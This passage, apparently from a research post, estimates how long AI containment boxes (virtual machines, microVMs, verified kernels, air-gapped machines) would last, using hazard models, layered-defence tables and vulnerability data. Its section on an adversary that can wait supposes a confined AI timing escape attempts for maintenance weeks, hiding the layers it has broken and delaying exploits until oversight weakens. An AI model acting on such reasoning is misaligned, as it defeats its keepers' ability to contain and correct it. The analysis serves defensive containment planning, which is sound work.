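The equality also fails when there are a great many rare flaws. In *Why Information Security is Hard*, Anderson imagined a program with a million bugs, each of which takes an average of a billion hours of testing to find. An attacker who tests for 1,000 hours a year will find about one. A defender who tests for ten million hours a year, 10,000 times as long, will find about 10,000 bugs but has only a 1% chance of finding the attacker's. (Anderson gives 100,000 bugs and 10%, which would require ten times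 as much defensive testing.)

Anderson also suggested ways around this problem. A single fix, such as a better compiler, may remove a whole class of flaws. Designers can also keep the security-critical part small, as Bernstein suggested. Anderson doubted in 2001 that software companies would want to do this, because it makes work harder for the developers who build on their products. That reason does not apply to people containing an AI system, who have no such customers.

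Defenders can also limit the harm from bugs they fail to find. A flaw that lets an AI out of its virtual machine does much less harm if an alarm then cuts the power. In *The worst truism in information security*, Gaynor objects to the saying that attackers need just one vulnerability while defenders need to be perfect, because it suggests that anything short of perfection is worthless.

### Are defenders getting ahead?

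A thirty-year estimate depends heavily on whether flaws run out. If the failure rate follows *K*/*t*, each doubling of the total testing finds about the same number of flaws, and the supply seems endless for a very long time. However, The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos* quotes Firefox's chief technology officer, Bobby Holley, as saying that the defects are "finite" and that defenders can "finally find them all".

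The numbers of disclosed and fixed vulnerabilities are still rising. *Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026) reports more than 100,000 publicly disclosed vulnerabilities in 2026 by 13 November, more than double the total for 2025. Linux kernel developers fixed about 500 catalogued vulnerabilities per release in versions 6.9 to 6.19 and more than 1,500 in version 7.2 (*Число исправляемых CVE в ядре Linux приблизилось к 2000 на релиз*, 2026). *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel* (Fadilpašić, 2026) describes a large batch of such repairs by OpenAI.

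These figures count flaws that people found and fixed, so they do not show that Linux has become less secure. Under either view, reports would jump when searching suddenly became easier. The two views should become distinguishable later, when reports either dwindle or keep coming for as long as people keep searching harder.

Fixes may now be arriving faster than new reports in one part of the Linux kernel, eBPF, which runs small sandboxed programs inside the kernel and so is quite relevant to containment. Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds Wonders If Linux's AI-Prompted Patch Flood Has Peaked* (2026) quotes Torvalds, who leads Linux's development, passing on this claim. Torvalds thought most other areas had not reached that point. Another kernel developer, Lorenzo Stoakes, had just cut back on reviewing other people's code because AI had increased the workload so much.

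Schneier (2026), in *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox*, agrees that the technology favours defenders, but only if they can write patches and get them to users quickly. Patching quickly also has risks. Hendrix and Faler mention outages at Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and the US aviation regulator in a single week, which press reports linked to the rush to patch. Most reliability models assume that every repair works, but Littlewood and Strigini warned that a bad repair can make a system worse by any amount, and that the only way to gain confidence in a repair seems to be to run the system for a long time afterwards.

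### Hazards that rise and fall

A constant hazard is convenient to assume but not very plausible. Suppose a box starts with a hazard of 0.1% a year, which doubles every five years as attackers improve. The hazard integrated over thirty years is 0.001 × (5/ln 2) × (2^6 − 1), or about 0.45, so the chance that the box holds for all thirty years is exp(−0.45), or roughly 63%. The table compares this with other hazard patterns.

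| Starting hazard and how it changes | Hazard after thirty years | Chance of lasting thirty years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1%, constant | 0.1% | 97% |
| 0.1%, doubling every five years | 6.4% | 63% |
| 0.1%, doubling every three years | About 100% | 1% |
| 5%, constant | 5% | 22% |
| 5%, falling exponentially with a five-year time constant | 0.01% | 78% |
| 5%, falling in proportion to 1/*t* | 0.7% | 61% |
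| 5%, falling exponentially but reset to 5% every five years | 1.8%, just before a reset | 39% |

(A five-year time constant means that the hazard falls to 37% of its previous value every five years.)

An excellent box that slowly falls behind can therefore do worse than a mediocre one that its operators keep improving. If the hazard doubles every three years, the excellent box has only a 1% chance of holding. That growth rate would not be surprising, given that models became about ninety times as successful at attacking Firefox between two generations. However, skill at attacking a browser may not translate directly into escapes.

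In the exponential case, most of the danger comes early. The box has an 85% chance of surviving its first five years and, if it does, a good chance of lasting the rest of the period. This is a reason to put a weaker or less valuable model in a new box first. Under Anderson's slower 1/*t* decline, the hazard falls just as fast at first but never becomes negligible, which lowers the chance of lasting thirty years by 17 percentage points.

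The last row describes keepers who upgrade the model every five years. Each new model finds flaws its predecessor missed, so the hazard goes back up, and the chance of lasting thirty years is half what it would be with a single model. This pessimistically assumes that each upgrade undoes all the progress. Keepers could preserve some of it by using a copy of the new model to search the box for flaws before they install it.

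A hazard can also jump without any upgrade. Banks had used special processors to protect cash-machine PINs for about twenty years, and few people outside the payment industry paid them any attention. According to Anderson, after researchers published the first attacks in late 2000, others soon found many more, and the technology became largely ineffective. Just before the first attacks, Littlewood and Strigini's formula would have given the processors a 50% chance of another twenty years without failure.

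Anderson's other example shows how attackers can gain a motive. In the early 1990s, Sky TV encrypted the channel that showed *Star Trek*, so students in Germany could no longer watch it legally and put considerable effort into breaking the encryption. The system was no weaker than before, but it faced more determined attackers. Similarly, a confined AI could become much more valuable to thieves if it turned out to have an ability that no other model had.

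### Layers, common causes and fleets

Suppose a containment system has three layers, each with a 10% chance of failing in any year, and the AI escapes only if all three are broken at once. If the layers fail independently and operators repair every broken layer at the end of each year, the chance of escape is 0.1³, or 0.1% a year. Over thirty years that comes to about 3%, which is low given how often each layer fails.

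The thirty-year risk of 3% depends heavily on the assumptions that the layers fail independently and that failed layers are repaired. Suppose instead that 5% of each layer's failures come from an event that defeats all three, such as a processor flaw. This adds 0.5 percentage points to the annual risk and raises the thirty-year risk to 16%. If the layers are independent but never repaired, each has a 96% chance of failing at some point in the thirty years, and the risk that all three do is 88%.

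| Three layers, each failing with a 10% chance a year | Independent failures | 5% of failures from a common cause |
|---|---|---|
| Repaired every month | 0.02% | 14% |
| Repaired every year | 3% | 16% |
| Repaired every five years | 35% | Not much higher, about 41% |
| Never repaired | 88% | About 89% |

Faster repairs help enormously when layers fail independently, but they soon stop helping when a single event can break every layer at once, because no layer is left to contain the system during repairs. A fourth layer would not help much either, reducing the 16% only to about 14%. Keepers with three decent layers should work on making them more different rather than on adding another.

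Experiments give little support for assuming that different versions of a program fail independently. In a study by Knight and Leveson, which Butler and Finelli describe, 27 separately written versions of a program each processed a million inputs. They failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are harder than others, so if one version fails on an input, another is more likely to fail on it too, even if the teams that wrote them never met. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, in *Modelling software design diversity*, say there is still clear evidence that using different versions has some benefit over using a single version, but no agreement about how much.

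Common causes are also very hard to find by testing. Butler and Finelli imagined versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours and fail together once in ten million hours. A tester who ran them for a hundred years would most likely see no joint failure. If the tester then concluded that the versions failed independently, the system would look hundreds of times as reliable as it was. In the three-layer box, the common cause occurs on average once in 200 years, so its keepers would probably not learn of it from experience before it mattered.

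A company with a hundred boxes faces much stricter requirements. If the boxes fail independently, a 90% chance that all of them last thirty years requires a hazard of 0.0035% a year for each, and demonstrating that would take about 85,000 failure-free box-years. If each box instead had a hazard of 0.1% a year, the chance that all of them would last is 5%. If half of that hazard came from events that strike every box together, the chance would rise to 22%, but there would also be a 1.5% chance of losing all the boxes in a single event.

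### An adversary that can wait

All these models treat failures as random accidents. A confined AI might instead choose when to cause a failure, and this possibility affects nearly every figure above.

If an AI tries to escape once a year, how long containment is likely to last depends on when it tries. In a hypothetical case, an attempt has a 1% chance of success in an ordinary week, but a 10% chance in the two weeks each year when staff install new equipment. Containment then has a 67% chance of lasting thirty years if the AI picks its week at random, but a 4% chance if it always waits for an installation week. A test with random attacks would measure the average chance of success, which is little help in estimating the second figure.

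A clean record is also less informative if the AI can wait. An AI that found a way out in its third year might not use it until its twentieth, when half the staff had left and the budget had shrunk. Seventeen years without an incident would make the operators more confident in containment that the AI could already escape. Long delays have precedent among human attackers, who have kept working exploits secret for years.

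Hidden damage raises the risk most when containment relies on layers. In the three-layer example, yearly repairs kept the risk at 3%, but keepers can repair only the layers they know are broken. If the AI can hide every break, no layer gets repaired and the risk is 88%, the same as for a box that nobody maintains. Keepers would do better to rebuild each layer on a schedule, whether or not it seems broken, as long as the AI cannot break it again in the same way.

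The same reasoning offers the keepers some reassurance, because an AI that expects to be shut down after a failed attempt may get only one. In the maintenance example, the box would have a 90% chance of holding against a single well-timed attempt. But the AI is limited to one attempt only if the keepers notice it and stop the system. In June 2026, OpenAI's staff decided instead that the test could go on.

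Littlewood and Strigini noted that a program's reliability always refers to a particular environment, and that nobody knew how to measure the "stress" an environment puts on software. Most programs run in an environment that stays roughly the same, but a containment system's environment includes an AI that may be studying it, so reliability figures from ordinary use are likely to be too optimistic.

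### Four boxes

It is still possible to give rough numbers for particular designs, but the ranges below are illustrations, not measurements. They assume constant hazards and a capable AI that keeps looking for a way out.

Every box gets a hazard of 0.2% to 0.5% a year for its staff and for thieves. The lower figure is the estimate for high-containment laboratories, and the higher one adds roughly the insider risk from the earlier example of 80 people with access to the weights. The rest depends on the design:

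- **An ordinary virtual machine.** The record of KVM suggests 1.5 to 2.2 serious flaws a year. If defenders find flaws between one and 32 times as fast as the AI does, the AI finds any given flaw first between 50% and 3% of the time.
- **A maintained microVM.** The AI can reach fewer flaws, perhaps one every one to ten years, and the defenders search harder, so the AI finds each one first between 20% and 3% of the time. The one critical flaw from Vercel's bounty suggests the worse end of the range for flaws. The failed attempts against Firecracker and against a patched sandbox suggest the better end.
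- **A verified kernel on dedicated hardware.** The range of 0.1% to 3% a year covers unproved code, false assumptions and hardware faults. It is mostly judgement, because seL4's record alone could not rule out a much higher figure. It also assumes that the proof covers the machine in question.
- **A sealed, air-gapped machine.** Staff carry something across the gap between 12 times a year (monthly updates) and 64 times (weekly results as well). Each crossing has a one-in-10,000 chance of letting something harmful through.

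| Box | Total hazard per year | Chance of lasting thirty years | Input that moves the result most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary virtual machine | 4.7% to 110% | Almost nil to 24% | How often defenders find a flaw before the AI does |
| Maintained microVM | 0.5% to 20% | 0.2% to 86% | The number of flaws within the AI's reach, mainly in the host kernel |
| Verified kernel, dedicated hardware | 0.3% to 3.5% | 35% to 91% | Unproved code and hardware |
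| Sealed, air-gapped machine | 0.3% to 1.1% | 71% to 91% | The number and danger of crossings |

The rows describe different events. An AI that escapes from a virtual machine has reached the host, where other barriers may still stop it, whereas a failure of the air-gapped machine means that something harmful has left the building. Keepers would be wise to combine the designs.

The ordinary virtual machine does badly under almost any assumptions. Even if its defenders found flaws 100 times as fast as the AI, it would have only about a 60% chance of lasting thirty years. For the microVM, the range is so wide that it hardly counts as an estimate. If the AI finds one flaw in ten before the defenders do, the microVM has a 70% chance of lasting thirty years with one reachable flaw every ten years, but a 5% chance with one every year. The many kernel repairs now being made will either remove most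 of those flaws or show how many there are.

Better hardware would improve the verified kernel's chance of holding more than better staff would. That chance is 91% under the best assumptions about both. It falls to 38% if only the assumptions about hardware and unproved code are changed to the worst case, but only to 84% if the assumptions about staff and theft are changed instead.

The air-gapped machine has the narrowest range, partly because the calculation fixes the risk of each crossing at one in 10,000. If the risk were one in 1,000, the busier machine's chance of lasting thirty years would fall from 71% to 13%. Nobody has measured this risk for files written by a capable AI that is trying to escape.
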